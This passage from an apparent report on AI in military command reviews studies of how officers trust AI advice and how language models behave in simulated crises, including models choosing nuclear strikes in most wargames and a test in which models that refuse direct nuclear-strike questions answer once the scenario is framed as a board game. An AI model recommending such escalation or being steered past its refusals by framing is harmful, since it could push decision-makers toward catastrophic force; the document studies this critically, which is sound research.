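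The Alan Turing Institute's *AI Won't Replace the General* (2025) examines AI in British battlefield command, drawing on published research and interviews with defence practitioners, legal experts and people leading the adoption of AI. It lists difficulties similar to those the American respondents raised, including the limits of the technology, legal accountability and the role of private companies. Such interviews are good for identifying difficulties, but they cannot show how many British generals understand them.

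### What AI instruction leaders receive

Governments have at least agreed on what leaders should learn. By October 2024, nearly 60 countries had endorsed the Political Declaration on Responsible Military Use of Artificial Intelligence and Autonomy. The declaration says states should train personnel who "use or approve the use of" military AI to understand the systems' capabilities and limitations well enough to make judgements that suit the context and to reduce the risk of automation bias (quoted in Kahn, Horowitz and Samotin, *What is Human in Judgment?*, 2026).

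The word "approve" extends the duty beyond the analyst at the screen to the general who decides which headquarters will use the software. It is less clear whether "personnel" includes a defence minister. The provision also sets no standard for "sufficiently", so a state could claim to meet it with a one-hour briefing.

The best-documented training is for people at the start of their careers. At the US Military Academy at West Point, every cadet learns to work with AI and computing tools, whatever their major. The academy made "The Human and the Machine" its theme for the 2024–25 academic year. Kahn and colleagues note that cadets have a strong incentive to learn, since they can expect to use these systems in combat. But a cadet who graduates in 2027 is unlikely to become a general before about 2050. Those who approve AI today left the academy long before it taught any of this, and must have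 learned what they know in staff colleges, in short courses or on the job.

In the *Journal on Baltic Security*, Combes (2025), who teaches at the Baltic Defence College, writes that military educators have to teach future commanders about "tools we cannot show them" and methods the educators haven't yet mastered. Some of the tools are presumably classified, and others change faster than a syllabus can. Students who only hear a lecture on a targeting system don't see it make errors, such as mislabeling a truck. The officers who used Donovan in the War College's games did see a plausible plan fail, which may have taught them more than a lecture would.

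Official reports can help, depending on who writes them and what they count. The UK Ministry of Defence's *Laying the Groundwork* (2025), a report by the ministry's Responsible AI Senior Officers, covers progress since 2024 and the step from policy to practice. A ministry's account of its own progress is useful, but it is not an outside audit. To assess leaders' understanding, an auditor would list everyone with the authority to approve a military AI system, then find out what instruction each had received, when, and from whom. The date matters because a course on the language models of 2023 may now mislead. The teacher matters because a vendor's course will probably explain the product's features better than its failures.

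Even if every leader attended a course on AI, that would not show whether they understand how much AI in command is safe. A minister can sit through a course and remember only that the system is "99% accurate", so finding out what leaders know requires testing them.

### What a test of their knowledge would ask

Such a test should leave out questions on which specialists disagree, because examiners could not mark a leader's answers right or wrong. For example, Tkeshelashvili and colleagues asked respondents for the probability that AI would operate outside human control within ten years. The median answer was 33%, but the middle half of the answers ranged from 15% to 75%.

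A survey of leaders' understanding should also leave out most of computer science. A minister doesn't need to know how a neural network adjusts its parameters, any more than how a jet engine works. The survey should test whether the minister would notice that a system is unsuitable for the decision at hand. Many questions about this have clear answers, and for some the right answer is that nobody knows.

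| Question | A good answer | What a bad answer would suggest |
|---|---|---|
| How often does this detector miss a missile launcher in fog? | The measured rate and the date of the test, or "nobody has measured it" | The leader applies one accuracy figure to all conditions |
| A "99% accurate" system warns of an attack. How likely is an attack? | It depends on the false-alarm rate and on how likely an attack was beforehand | The leader treats accuracy as certainty |
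| Three systems agree. What do you want to know? | Whether they share data, sensors or an underlying model | The leader counts one mistake as three confirmations |
| A model puts the chance that the enemy will hold its fire at 80%. What is the figure based on? | Judgement or simulation, because there is no record of enough similar crises | The leader reads it like a weather forecast |
| The vendor replaced the model last week. Do the old test results still apply? | Not until someone repeats the important tests | The leader trusts the product's name |
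| Does the system change as you use it? | Some do, but many stay the same until the developer updates them | The leader misunderstands when new tests are necessary |

Specialists can get the last question wrong too. Turunen and Keinonen write that AI systems can correct their own algorithms and add or remove parameters, even in ways that break the rules the systems were given. This may be true of some systems, but a typical language model keeps the same parameters until its developer changes them. An officer who doesn't know this might wrongly expect such a model to learn from its mistakes.

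The examiner should also record how sure each leader is, because one who knows little but realises it will ask for help. One simple method is to give leaders a series of true-or-false statements and ask how likely they think each of their answers is to be right. The Brier score, which forecasters use, then averages the squared errors:

Brier score = (1/*n*) × Σ (*p* − *o*)²

Here *n* is the number of statements, *p* is the leader's stated confidence in an answer, and *o* is 1 if the answer is right and 0 if it is wrong. Lower scores are better. Suppose two generals each get six out of ten right. The first is 90% sure of every answer and scores 0.33. The second is 60% sure and scores 0.24. Someone who tossed a coin for each answer and reported being 50% sure would score 0.25. The first general knows as much as the second, but is so overconfident that the score is worse than the coin-tosser's.

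A written exam is a weak test because leaders don't decide alone. Their staff can look up a failure rate if someone thinks to ask for it. A more realistic test would give the leader a short briefing that recommends a strike based on a detection made in fog but omits the detector's accuracy in fog. The examiner would note whether the leader asks about the conditions, asks who has checked the image, or approves the strike without asking. Half the leaders could receive a version that includes the accuracy figure, to see whether it changes their decision, since leaders who ignore the figure need different help from those who never think to ask for it.

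Persuading ministers to take part would be harder than writing the questions. A poor result could end a minister's career if it leaked, and those who know least have the most reason to refuse. Examiners could promise to publish only group results, but a country has one defence minister at a time, so assembling a group of them would take decades. It would be better to start with senior officers, because war colleges and staff courses already bring hundreds of them together and examine them.

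## Whether officers trust AI too much or too little

Several research teams have observed how officers and cadets use advice from AI, although the decisions they tested were simpler than those a minister faces. In the most informative experiments, participants answer a question, see advice from an AI system or a human analyst, and may then change their answer. Because the researchers know when the advice is wrong, they can distinguish justified reliance on AI from automation bias. The results conflict, partly because researchers define trust differently.

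### Why a little knowledge may be the risky amount

Horowitz and Kahn (2023), in *Bending the Automation Bias Curve*, tested about 9,000 adults, roughly 1,000 in each of nine countries, including the United States, Britain, China, Russia and Japan. They ran the survey in 2022, and International Studies Quarterly published the study in 2024. Participants judged whether aircraft in pictures were friendly or hostile. They did five practice rounds with feedback, then ten rounds with a time limit.

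In most rounds, an AI algorithm or a human analyst then gave advice, and participants could keep their own answer or switch. Participants read either that the adviser had undergone extensive testing and training or that it was still in testing. The descriptions were unrelated to the adviser's real accuracy, because a random draw made the advice right about half the time.

Horowitz and Kahn also scored each participant's background in AI from 0 to 1, using a short quiz and questions about familiarity and experience. They estimate that participants with no background switched their answer after AI advice 20% of the time, compared with 25% for those with a middling background and 16% for those at the top of the scale. They explain this by the Dunning–Kruger effect, the tendency of beginners to overrate how much they understand. In their account, people who know nothing about AI are wary of it,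 those who know a little trust it without knowing its limits, and experts know when to check it. If this is right, a minister who has seen one impressive demonstration could be more willing to accept bad advice than one who has seen none.

But switching more often isn't necessarily over-trust, because half the advice was right and many of the extra switches corrected a mistake. The results for participants who had done badly in practice are better evidence. Among those with little background in AI, about 50% of switches replaced a wrong answer with a right one, compared with nearly 70% among those with a lot. Knowledge of AI seems to have helped these people tell good advice from bad, which calibrated trust requires.

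It is also unclear what level of knowledge is riskiest. In the regression behind these estimates, a background score of *b* changes the logarithm of the odds of switching by 1.289*b* − 1.547*b*². Switching is therefore most likely at *b* = 0.42, a higher score than at least three-quarters of participants had. In the raw averages, the peak was near the typical score of about 0.2. The 16% estimate appears to describe a score of 1, which nobody reached. At 0.86, about the highest score in the survey, the formula gives 19%, almost the same as for a complete beginner. The survey is good evidence that people with some knowledge of AI rely on it more than people with none. It is much weaker evidence about experts, because only 25 of the 9,000 participants answered both quiz questions correctly.

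Participants who distrusted AI in general paid little attention to how much testing an algorithm had supposedly undergone, while those with more trust in AI were more likely to follow one described as well tested. Good test results may therefore do little to persuade a general who distrusts AI.

### West Point cadets and comparable civilians

Kahn and colleagues repeated the experiment in May 2025 with 236 West Point cadets and compared the cadets with 702 of the earlier participants who had attended university and were 25 or younger. The cadets came from a compulsory course in international relations, so they were not all engineers or AI enthusiasts. About 45% of those invited took part, for a tiny amount of course credit.

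Participants identified each aircraft by comparing the taper of its wings and the shapes of its wing tips and tail. They had seven or ten seconds in each of the ten trials. The first five trials hid these features only partly, so a careful person could still find the right answer. The last five were harder, and some hid one feature completely.

Cadets changed their answers 6.5% of the time, compared with 11.6% for the civilians. Summary statistics elsewhere in the paper give rates of 14% and 23%, but by both measures cadets switched about 40% less often. Cadets switched 8.5% of the time when the adviser was described as well tested and 4.6% when it was described as still in testing, while the description made almost no difference to civilians. Whether the adviser was human or AI mattered little to the cadets.

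An army would want officers to respond to testing this way if the claims about it are true. In this experiment the claims were empty, and the cadets had no way to find out. A vendor's exaggerated claim could have affected them the same way.

To measure errors, Kahn and colleagues used only the five easier trials and only advice from the AI. They sorted the results into four outcomes:

| | Participant switches to the AI's answer | Participant keeps their own answer |
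|---|---|---|
| AI is right | Correct use | Algorithm aversion |
| AI is wrong | Automation bias | Correct rejection |

In one study, cadets followed wrong AI advice in 3.9% of trials and civilians in 9.0%. Both groups rejected right advice far more often, cadets in 44.4% of trials and civilians in 45.1%. On these figures, too little trust is a much bigger problem than too much, and cadets are no better than civilians at avoiding it.

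The figures for rejected advice are probably far too high. Kahn and colleagues write that they looked for trials in which the AI contradicted the participant's first answer, but their count for cadets seems to include nearly every trial with AI advice, even when the cadet and the AI already agreed. With 236 cadets, five easy trials each, and AI advice in four of the nine conditions, there would be about 524 trials with advice, and the count is 516. The advice would have been right in about 258 of those, and Kahn and colleagues list 229 as rejections. For all 229 to be real rejections, the cadets' first answers in those 258 trials must have been wrong almost nine times in ten, yet cadets got 77% of the practice rounds right. Most of the 229 were probably cases in which a cadet kept a right answer that the AI agreed with.

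The counts of people who followed wrong advice don't have this problem, because anyone who switched to the AI's wrong answer must have disagreed with it first. The rates are roughly twice as high when calculated only from the trials in which the AI was wrong, at about 8% for cadets and 18% for civilians.

### Were the cadets simply better at the task?

The civilians got only 52% of the practice rounds right, barely better than tossing a coin. Someone who is guessing has good reason to take advice. Suppose a person's first answer is right with probability *a*, the AI's answer is right with probability *r*, and their errors are independent. There are only two possible answers, so when they disagree, exactly one of them is right. The chance that it is the AI is:

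*r*(1 − *a*) / [*r*(1 − *a*) + *a*(1 − *r*)]

Someone who disagrees with the AI should give it a better than 50% chance of being right whenever *r* is greater than *a*. If both groups believed that the AI was right 70% of the time, a typical civilian who disagreed with it should give it a 68% chance of being right and switch, while a typical cadet should give it a 41% chance and keep their original answer. The cadets would then follow wrong advice less often than the civilians without understanding AI any better.

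Kahn and colleagues ran a regression on the easy trials with wrong AI advice, controlling for practice scores, age, sex, attitudes to AI and background in AI. They estimate that cadets followed the wrong advice 8.3% of the time (95% confidence interval 4.4% to 12.1%) and civilians 18.2% (15.0% to 21.3%). The intervals do not overlap, and practice scores had no clear effect.

But five practice rounds are a poor measure of skill. If all the civilians had been equally skilled, luck alone would have given their scores a standard deviation of about 22 percentage points, and the actual figure was 25. Most of the variation was therefore luck, and adjusting for the scores removes only part of any real difference in skill. In the much larger nine-country survey, practice scores did predict how often people switched after AI advice. Those who got every practice round wrong switched more than 25% of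 the time, compared with 18% for those with perfect scores. Adjusting for practice scores therefore weakens the rival explanation but does not rule it out.

Knowledge of AI doesn't obviously explain the cadets' advantage either. They knew more than the civilians, and 33 of the 236 answered both quiz questions correctly. But their average background score was 0.41, almost exactly where reliance on AI peaks in Horowitz and Kahn's regression. If that curve applied to cadets, they should have been among the most reliant, though the comparison is rough because the two studies weighted the score slightly differently. Within the cadet study, background in AI did not predict who followed wrong advice.

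The groups also differed in other ways. The civilians lived in nine countries and answered in 2022, before most people had used a chatbot, whereas the cadets had chosen a military career and answered in 2025. The result for cadets also rests on only 20 trials in which a cadet switched to a wrong answer. We can reasonably conclude that these cadets rarely followed the AI's mistakes on a task they could do themselves, and that nobody yet knows why.

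### Israeli personnel and a replica targeting system

*Black Box Warfare* (2026), an article in the Journal of Conflict Resolution, describes two experiments on how 2,015 Israeli military personnel decide whether to approve air strikes. Yahli Shereshevsky, a law lecturer at the University of Haifa, ran them with the political scientist Michael Gross and with Ryan Shandler of Georgia Tech. They built a close replica of a real decision-support system for targeting and compared how participants responded to intelligence from the system and from human analysts.

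When Shereshevsky, Gross and Shandler planned their project in *The Use of Military AI Tools vs. “Traditional” Decision-Making in Targeting Processes*, they left open whether soldiers would defer more to AI or to humans. Soldiers might defer to a machine because it seems objective, or prefer humans because they can be held to account. Shereshevsky (2026) reports in *The Effect of Military AI on Contemporary Battlefields* that participants approved strikes more readily when the source was a human intelligence officer than when it was AI. The gap was especially clear when a strike would do a lot of collateral damage, meaning harm to civilians and their property. More detailed information removed the gap, and the team found no evidence of automation bias.

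This is the largest of the military experiments, and its participants judged something close to a real wartime decision. It is strong evidence against the assumption that soldiers will approve whatever a machine proposes. It is harder to tell whether the participants trusted the AI too little, because preferring human sources can be rational.

Suppose an officer believes that human analysts are right about a target 95% of the time and the AI 85%. If a wrong strike is three times as bad as letting a real target escape, the officer should approve any strike with more than a 75% chance of being right, which includes strikes based on either source. If civilians nearby make a wrong strike nine times as bad, the threshold rises to 90%, and the officer should approve only strikes based on the analysts' judgment. The officer would show no aversion to AI in the first case and strong aversion in the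 second, but if the two accuracy figures are correct, the officer's trust is calibrated in both.

Participants may also have trusted both sources too much. If 60 of 100 proposed strikes were justified, officers who approved 90 on the analysts' advice and 80 on the AI's would appear averse to AI, yet they would have approved at least 20 unjustified strikes on its advice. Comparing the two sources can't reveal this error. To detect it, researchers would have to include recommendations they know to be wrong, as Kahn and colleagues did.

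Shereshevsky warns that this is a single study with clear limitations. An experiment also lacks the fatigue and anger of a real campaign, so it can't settle how operators used such systems in Gaza.

### What senior officers say they would trust

The participants closest to becoming generals or admirals were the officers in Lushenko's experiment, which ran at the US Army and Naval War Colleges in October 2023. *Trust but verify* (Lushenko, 2024) reports usable answers from nearly 100 of them and describes the group as a convenience sample that does not represent the whole military.

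Each officer read nine scenarios about a large war in which the US Army used a new AI-enabled technology. A computer varied nine features of each scenario at random, such as the technology's precision, its degree of autonomy and the number of civilians who died. The officer then rated their trust in the technology from 1 to 5, and Lushenko converted the ratings to a scale from 0 to 1. Because each officer judged nine scenarios, the experiment produced more than 800 ratings, enough to estimate the average effect of several features:

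| Change in the scenario | Effect on trust (scale of 0 to 1) |
|---|---|
| Most civilian deaths instead of fewest | −0.31 |
| Maximum precision instead of moderate | +0.11 |
| Full autonomy instead of control shared with a human | −0.09 |
| International regulation instead of none | +0.09 |
| Intelligence collection instead of strikes | +0.07 |
| High contribution to the mission instead of medium | +0.05 |

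An effect of 0.31 is about one and a quarter points on the original five-point scale. Civilian deaths mattered nearly three times as much as precision. Officers were particularly wary of strikes by fully autonomous systems. Learning that a rival such as China or Russia had also adopted the technology made no clear difference, which is mildly reassuring given fears that competition alone will make officers trust AI.

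These preferences are sensible, and they contradict the view that senior officers accept AI uncritically. But the scenarios stated how precise the technology was, how many people it killed and how much it helped. In a crisis, an officer has to decide before knowing any of this. The experiment shows what would lead these officers to trust a system, but it did not test whether they could recognise a trustworthy one.

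Lushenko presents the results as evidence about strategic decisions, but the scenarios were about technology that an army uses in the field, for tasks such as strikes, relaying communications and protecting troops. None involved weighing an AI's advice on whether to start or end a war. In 2024, Lushenko described the same experiment as a study of trust in AI on the battlefield. The 2026 article argues that attitudes probably carry over between levels of command, and suggests that researchers who disagree add explicitly strategic scenarios. Without such scenarios, the results are better evidence about what senior officers want from battlefield equipment than about how they would advise a president.

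In November 2023 Lushenko gave the survey to nearly 500 cadets in the Reserve Officers' Training Corps, which trains students at civilian universities to become officers. The cadets trusted AI more than the senior officers did and were more willing to work with less accurate systems, especially if these contributed a lot to the mission. These differences make it harder to justify using cadets as stand-ins for generals. They also suggest that being young and used to technology does not by itself make an officer careful.

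### Why the results differ

In a smaller experiment, AI advice made no detectable difference. For *Do AI-Enabled Decision-Support Systems Improve Ethical Choices on the Battlefield?*, Dobos, Boshuijzen-van Burken and colleagues showed 81 Australian officer cadets short films in 2024 in which a stranger approached friendly soldiers. Cadets were supposed to shoot only if they saw hostile intent. Some films carried labels like those of object-recognition software, and some of the labels were wrong. Neither right nor wrong labels had a statistically significant effect on how often cadets made the correct choice.

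With 81 participants, the experiment could have missed a moderate effect, but it did detect large ones. In one setting, cadets did much worse when the stranger held a camera instead of a rifle, and correct labels did not measurably help them. Dobos and colleagues suggest that the cadets trusted what they saw themselves. The researchers had also warned the cadets that the labels might be wrong, which may have led some to ignore the labels.

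Whether people could check the advice probably explains much of the disagreement. The civilians in the aircraft experiment were close to guessing, and they switched most. The West Point cadets were better at the task and switched less, while the Australians could watch the stranger themselves. In the nine-country survey, people changed their answers about 3.5 percentage points more often after AI advice in the harder rounds. The Israeli personnel may have had little to check until the researchers gave them more detail, and with so much at stake, many refused.

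The experiments also differ in what happens when someone rejects the advice. Someone who rejects advice about an aircraft must still classify the aircraft as friendly or hostile, and either answer can be wrong, whereas an officer who rejects a proposed strike can usually wait for better intelligence. Aversion to AI in the Israeli experiments may partly reflect the safer option of waiting, which a commander whose own troops were under fire would not have.

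### What helps people judge AI better

Defense One (2026) reported the West Point study as showing that cadets "can be trained" to be more appropriately sceptical of AI. Kahn and colleagues say only that the cadets' education probably helped, and that they cannot prove it, because everyone at the academy receives that education and nobody in the comparison group did. An academy could test this by randomly choosing half of a class to take a course on AI's failures, then giving both halves the aircraft task before the other half takes the course. A good course would make cadets reject more wrong advice and accept more right advice. If cadets instead rejected more of both, the course would have taught them to distrust AI in general.

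A general warning may only make people distrust the software. The Australian cadets were told that labels could be wrong, but that gave them no way of knowing which ones to doubt. A more specific warning, for example that the software often mistakes cameras for rifles in poor light, would help them know when to look again.

The evidence that screen design matters is better, because the Israeli team varied the design deliberately. According to the abstract of their study, quoted by Schneier (2026) in *AI for Military Support*, explanations made participants less averse to AI and promoted "more thoughtful evaluations" of its recommendations. That is encouraging, but participants who treat AI and human sources more alike are not necessarily better at judging when to trust AI. If an explanation makes officers approve more strikes, it helps when the recommendation is right and does harm when it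 is wrong. Probasco and colleagues cite research on persuasive but false explanations, which shows that this harm is a real possibility.

Kahn and colleagues cite a 2025 review by Romeo and Conti that found that the most effective designs prompt users to question an output and verify it independently. Explanations that are too simple or too demanding can increase misplaced trust, especially among people who know little about AI. In the border dispute, a one-sentence explanation from the software of why it detected launchers in the missile column would probably be less useful than the original image, the weather at the time and a second sensor's view.

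It may also matter whether people see the AI's answer before forming their own. In the aircraft experiment, participants gave their own answer before seeing the AI's. An analyst using the Maven Smart System may see a yellow box around a possible target from the start. The low error rate at West Point might rise under that arrangement, although the Australian labels appeared on the film itself and still had no clear effect. An army could test both arrangements cheaply on its own analysts.

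### From cadets to presidents

Horowitz and Kahn justify testing the public partly by arguing that fairly junior personnel, not "elites working in the White House", identify aircraft. Their experiment and the West Point one are therefore better evidence about operators who can compare the AI's answer with a picture than about generals, and they are very weak evidence about presidents.

A president usually cannot check whether an AI is right. Someone with seven seconds and a clear view of an aircraft's tail knows something the AI may have missed, but a president who hears that satellites have detected a launch has no independent way to confirm it. In the formula above, the president's own *a* is close to chance, so it makes sense to believe any system that seems better than that. The president's response then depends almost entirely on what he or she believes about *r*, the system's accuracy.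 Unlike an operator, a president cannot make up for ignorance about AI with skill at the task.

The caution of the Israeli personnel may not carry over to nuclear decisions either. Refusing to strike was their safer choice, but a president who receives a missile warning may see no safe choice. Rejecting a true warning could mean losing the forces needed to respond, and accepting a false one could start a nuclear war. High stakes make people careful, but being careful doesn't settle whether to trust the warning.

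The experiments also gave people only ten trials, too few to get used to a system that is nearly always right. Kahn and colleagues cite a 2016 review by David Lyell and Enrico Coiera, which reported that people made more automation bias errors with consistently accurate systems than with systems whose accuracy varied. A warning system that had worked well for years would count as consistently accurate. The aircraft experiments did not measure errors of omission either, in which people fail to act because the AI raised no alarm and so gave them no advice to question.

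Generals and ministers also decide how everyone else will use the software, and experiments on individual recommendations cannot detect mistakes in those decisions. If a headquarters orders its staff to accept any detection that the AI scores above 80%, an analyst who obeys is not showing automation bias, even if the threshold is far too low. Shereshevsky gives the example of an army that used to find 100 lawful targets a year and now has software that finds 50 a day. Its officers might judge every target correctly while the campaign grew to a size that no leader had chosen.

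Finally, participants in these experiments knew when the advice came from AI. The Israeli personnel could discount it because the screen showed the source. A president can do the same only if the briefing discloses where AI contributed, as Shanahan wants.

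## What simulated crises show about AI advice and escalation

A president who knows that a recommendation came from an AI would also want to know whether that AI tends to recommend force. Jacquelyn Schneider has said that the models seem to understand escalation but not de-escalation, which suggests a tendency toward force. Since 2024, researchers have tested this by giving language models invented crises to handle, either as the leader of a state or as the leader's adviser. In one set of 21 games, whose players included Claude Sonnet 4, nuclear weapons were used in 20. In another test, five models, again including Claude Sonnet 4, chose the most aggressive option once in more than 700 decisions.

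### The first experiments

Most later studies cite an experiment by Rivera, Mukobi, Schneider and colleagues (2024), published in *Escalation Risks from Language Models in Military and Diplomatic Decision-Making*. They invented eight countries and had a single language model play all of them. On each of 14 simulated days, every country chose from 27 actions, ranging from trade talks to a nuclear attack. Another model summarised the consequences, and no human reviewed the decisions. The prompts described the actions as having real-world consequences and did not mention a simulation.

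Each action earned points for escalation, from −2 for a peaceful step to 4 for posturing, 28 for violence and 60 for a nuclear strike. The researchers ran each model ten times in each of three scenarios. These are the results for the neutral one, in which nobody had attacked anybody at the start:

| Model | Violent actions, non-nuclear (% of all actions) | Nuclear actions (% of all actions) | Average escalation score |
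|---|---|---|---|
| Claude 2.0 | 0.03 | 0 | 4.8 |
| GPT-4 | 0 | 0 | 9.8 |
| Llama-2-Chat | 2.6 | 0.2 | 4.4 |
| GPT-3.5 | 2.0 | 0.2 | 20.9 |
| GPT-4-Base | 5.7 | 7.1 | 19.1 |

All five models escalated at the start, and none de-escalated significantly over the two weeks. Their escalation scores rose over that period, but most of the increases were too small to distinguish from chance. GPT-4-Base once wrote "We have it! Let's use it" to justify a nuclear attack. OpenAI had not trained that model to follow instructions or avoid harm.

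The average score is a poor guide to how dangerous a model is. A general who chose the model with the lowest score in the table would have chosen Llama-2-Chat, which sometimes used nuclear weapons. GPT-4 scored more than twice as high without a single act of violence. The score adds up points over all of a country's actions, and GPT-4 took roughly three times as many as Llama-2-Chat.

Rivera and colleagues believed that people in similar wargames are more cautious, but they did not test people in their own. *Human vs. Machine* (2024), by Max Lamparth and colleagues, compared language models with human experts in a two-move wargame about a conflict between the United States and China. The models and the experts agreed on about half of the 21 possible actions. The models could be more aggressive than the experts on the rest, but how aggressive they were depended on the instructions, such as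 whether the researchers asked a model to write out a discussion among the players or only to state what the team would do. The written discussions contained little real exchange between the players, which is a serious gap because argument among advisers is one way a government catches a bad idea.

### Fifty words that cut escalation by half

Those models are all old now, but the experiment is still useful because other researchers have reused it. In *Managing Escalation in Off-the-Shelf Large Language Models*, Elbaum and Panter (2025) reran the neutral scenario with Mistral-7B, a small model with little safety training, to test whether a user with no technical skill could make the model less aggressive.

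The researchers first lowered the temperature, a setting that controls how random a model's answers are, from 1 to 0.01. This cut the average escalation score by 48%, from 6.4 to 3.3. They then put the temperature back to 1 and added fewer than 50 words to a prompt of about 1,800, asking the model to think privately about ways to de-escalate before it acted. This cut the score by 57% and eliminated nuclear strikes. A short summary of research on escalation cut the score by only 8%.

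Elbaum and Panter conclude that calls to restrict language models in national security are premature, but their results support a narrower conclusion. They tested one model and did not measure whether the countries achieved their aims, so a country could have scored well by giving in. Even the calmest versions escalated somewhat over the two weeks. And if a careful user can halve a model's aggression with 50 words, a careless user might double it with a prompt of the same length.

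Temperature could also work in the opposite direction. Suppose a model gives each possible answer a probability *p* at temperature 1. At temperature *T*, the probability becomes proportional to:

*p*^(1/*T*)

Lowering a model's temperature makes it choose its most likely answer more often. If a model has to answer "hold" or "strike", and answers "hold" 60% of the time at temperature 1, it will answer "hold" 69% of the time at 0.5 and virtually always at 0.01. If "strike" were the 60% answer instead, the model would recommend a strike virtually every time at 0.01. Mistral's most likely actions happened to be mild, but a commander who had heard that a low setting is "safe" could get the opposite result from a different model.

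### Once in 700 decisions

The most reassuring result comes from *An Analysis of AI Decision Under Risk* (2025), in which Kenneth Payne of King's College London tested whether language models follow prospect theory, the psychologists Daniel Kahneman and Amos Tversky's finding that people take bigger risks to avoid a loss than to make a gain. Five models from OpenAI, Anthropic and Google each faced crises with three options. In one version, negotiating was certain to win half a point of territory, matching the rival's move had a 50% chance of winning one point, and escalating had a 25% chance of winning two. Each option was worth half a point on average.

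Across three crises in English, the models escalated once in more than 700 decisions. But they behaved much as prospect theory predicts. In the border dispute, they matched the rival's move 75% of the time when the text described a loss to prevent, and 32% of the time when it described a gain to win. When Payne gave them the same dispute in French, they escalated in 12 of 245 decisions, still rarely but far more often than in English.

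Payne called the earlier warnings about escalation "overly simplistic". But escalating in this test failed three times in four and produced no better results on average, so a model had little reason to choose it. The result is weak evidence of what the same models would do if they expected escalation to work.

### Nuclear use in 95% of games

Six months later, Payne (2026) published results that seem to show the opposite. *AI Arms and Influence* describes 21 games in which GPT-5.2, Claude Sonnet 4 and Gemini 3 Flash played the leaders of two rival nuclear superpowers. Each turn, both leaders assessed the situation, predicted the rival's next move, announced an intended action and then secretly chose an action, which could differ from the announced one. They had 30 options, from complete surrender to all-out nuclear war.

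In 95% of the games, at least one side used tactical nuclear weapons, which are meant for the battlefield, and in 76% at least one side threatened a strategic nuclear attack. When one side took a nuclear step, even if only a threat, its opponent backed down a quarter of the time. Eight of the options were concessions, and no model chose any of them, even when losing badly.

The 95% figure is easy to misread. A critique on the forum LessWrong, *strategic nuclear war twice as likely to occur by accident*, notes that tactical strikes or worse made up at most 11% of any model's choices. Both figures can be right. An average game lasted about 16 turns, so the two sides made about 31 choices. If each choice had a 10% chance of being a nuclear strike, and the choices were independent, the chance of at least one strike in a game would be:

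1 − 0.9^31 ≈ 96%

A model that refrains from using nuclear weapons in nine out of ten decisions can still launch a strike in nearly every game, because each game involves many decisions. A minister who hears "95%" should therefore not take it to mean that the model recommends nuclear weapons 95% of the time. The result is still worrying, because a real crisis also involves many decisions and a single strike could be catastrophic.

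The critique's main objection is to how Payne's program simulated accidents. To imitate malfunctions and unauthorised acts, the program replaced a nuclear-level choice with a more aggressive one 46 times, and never with a milder one. Three games ended in all-out nuclear war, but in two of them GPT-5.2 had chosen something less extreme before the program overrode it. Only Gemini chose all-out war deliberately. Payne reports this but also describes GPT-5.2 in one passage as "willing" to go that far, which the evidence doesn't support.

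Deadlines made the most striking difference. In games with no time limit, GPT-5.2 was so restrained that it lost all four of its games against other models, and it used tactical nuclear weapons in 17% of its games. In games with a deadline, it used them every time and won six of eight. Payne warns that the deadlines came with different stories, so other details in those stories may have contributed. The number of games was also small. Even so, an official who had tested GPT-5.2 only without a deadline could have bought it believing it was a cautious adviser, then first consulted it when an ultimatum was about to expire.

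### A benchmark of nuclear decisions

Long games are hard to repeat many times, so researchers at CSIS and Scale AI, which sells Donovan, wrote 151 short scenarios instead for *The Nuclear Decision-Making Benchmark* (Jensen, Reynolds and colleagues, 2026). Half were about escalation and the rest about arms control and the spread of nuclear weapons. The researchers varied which country the model was advising and how the prompt described the danger. They ran every version five times on each of eight models, which produced about 380,000 answers.

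In the escalation scenarios, the models could recommend doing nothing, threatening or using conventional force, or threatening or using nuclear force. They recommended nuclear use in less than 2% of answers, and Claude Sonnet 4.5 never did. Nuclear threats were much more common. The share of answers recommending either nuclear threats or nuclear use ranged from 8% for ERNIE, from China's Baidu, to 23% for GLM, another Chinese model.

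For a leader, the inconsistency may be more worrying than the averages. When a model was asked the same escalation question five times, all five answers agreed only 43% of the time. For 24% of the questions, the same model recommended a nuclear option in some runs and a non-nuclear one in others. DeepSeek did this for 42% of the questions. Two officers who asked the same system the same question could get different advice, one to make a nuclear threat and the other to impose a blockade.

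The models' advice also varied by country. They recommended a nuclear option in 31% of answers when advising North Korea, 20% when advising Pakistan and about 10% when advising the United States. Some of this variation may be sensible, because Pakistan's declared posture threatens early nuclear use. An American planner who asks a model to play North Korea may therefore get either a plausible imitation of the regime or a stereotype of it, and the benchmark can't show which.

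Jensen and colleagues did not ask human experts the same questions, so nobody knows whether 8% or 23% is high. The models' answers also depended heavily on the list of options. When the researchers added "none of the above" to a sample of questions, the models chose it in 19% of escalation answers. They also chose it in 14 of 24 arms control answers, each time proposing to cooperate on certain conditions. Without that option, some of these models would have had to answer "do not cooperate" and would have looked more hostile than they were.

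### One model, several kinds of advice

The studies disagree partly because they tested different models. But GPT-5.2 appears in three of them, and its behaviour ranged from almost never using nuclear weapons to almost always using them:

| Set-up | Role | Nuclear use by GPT-5.2 |
|---|---|---|
| Multiple-choice questions (Jensen and colleagues, 2026) | Adviser | Under 2% of answers |
| Long game, no deadline (Payne, 2026) | Leader | 17% of games |
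| Long game with a deadline (Payne, 2026) | Leader | 100% of games |
| One move in a board game that a launch is certain to win (Touchent) | Adviser | 93–100% of runs |

The units differ because a game contains many choices and a run contains only one, but adjusting for this would not make the first row resemble the last.

The last row comes from Touchent's *Don't Want Your LLM to Recommend Nuclear Strike?* (2026). Touchent told nine models that they were advising a country called Alpha in the final round of a game. Alpha could destroy its opponent with nuclear weapons, and the opponent could not retaliate. Touchent also told each model that its leaders expected it to win, and did not mention civilians or ethics. Some models refuse to answer when asked directly whether to launch a nuclear strike, but all nine answered once Touchent described the scenario as a board game. A model's refusal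 in one test is therefore weak evidence that it would refuse in a headquarters, where the staff may well be running an exercise.

Launching was always the winning move in this game, so a model that launched was arguably playing well. How easily the model's decision changed is more informative. When Alpha was already winning and had no need to launch, Claude Sonnet 4.6 launched in 40% of runs in English and in none in Japanese. When Touchent added a seemingly sensible instruction to the English prompt, to write out all analysis in English, the rate rose to 93%. When the instruction was to write the analysis in Japanese instead, the rate was 37%. In Japanese, the model tended to raise moral concerns that were not in the prompt.

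Asking for advice in Japanese is not a reliable safeguard. Five of the nine models launched in most runs whatever the language. Switching to French eliminated launches by Claude Sonnet 4.6 in that scenario but raised Gemini Pro 3.1's launch rate from 53% to 100%. In Payne's border dispute, French made escalation more common. Models of the same brand can also differ sharply. When the two sides were evenly matched, Claude Sonnet 4.6 launched in 93% of English runs and Claude Opus 4.6 in none.

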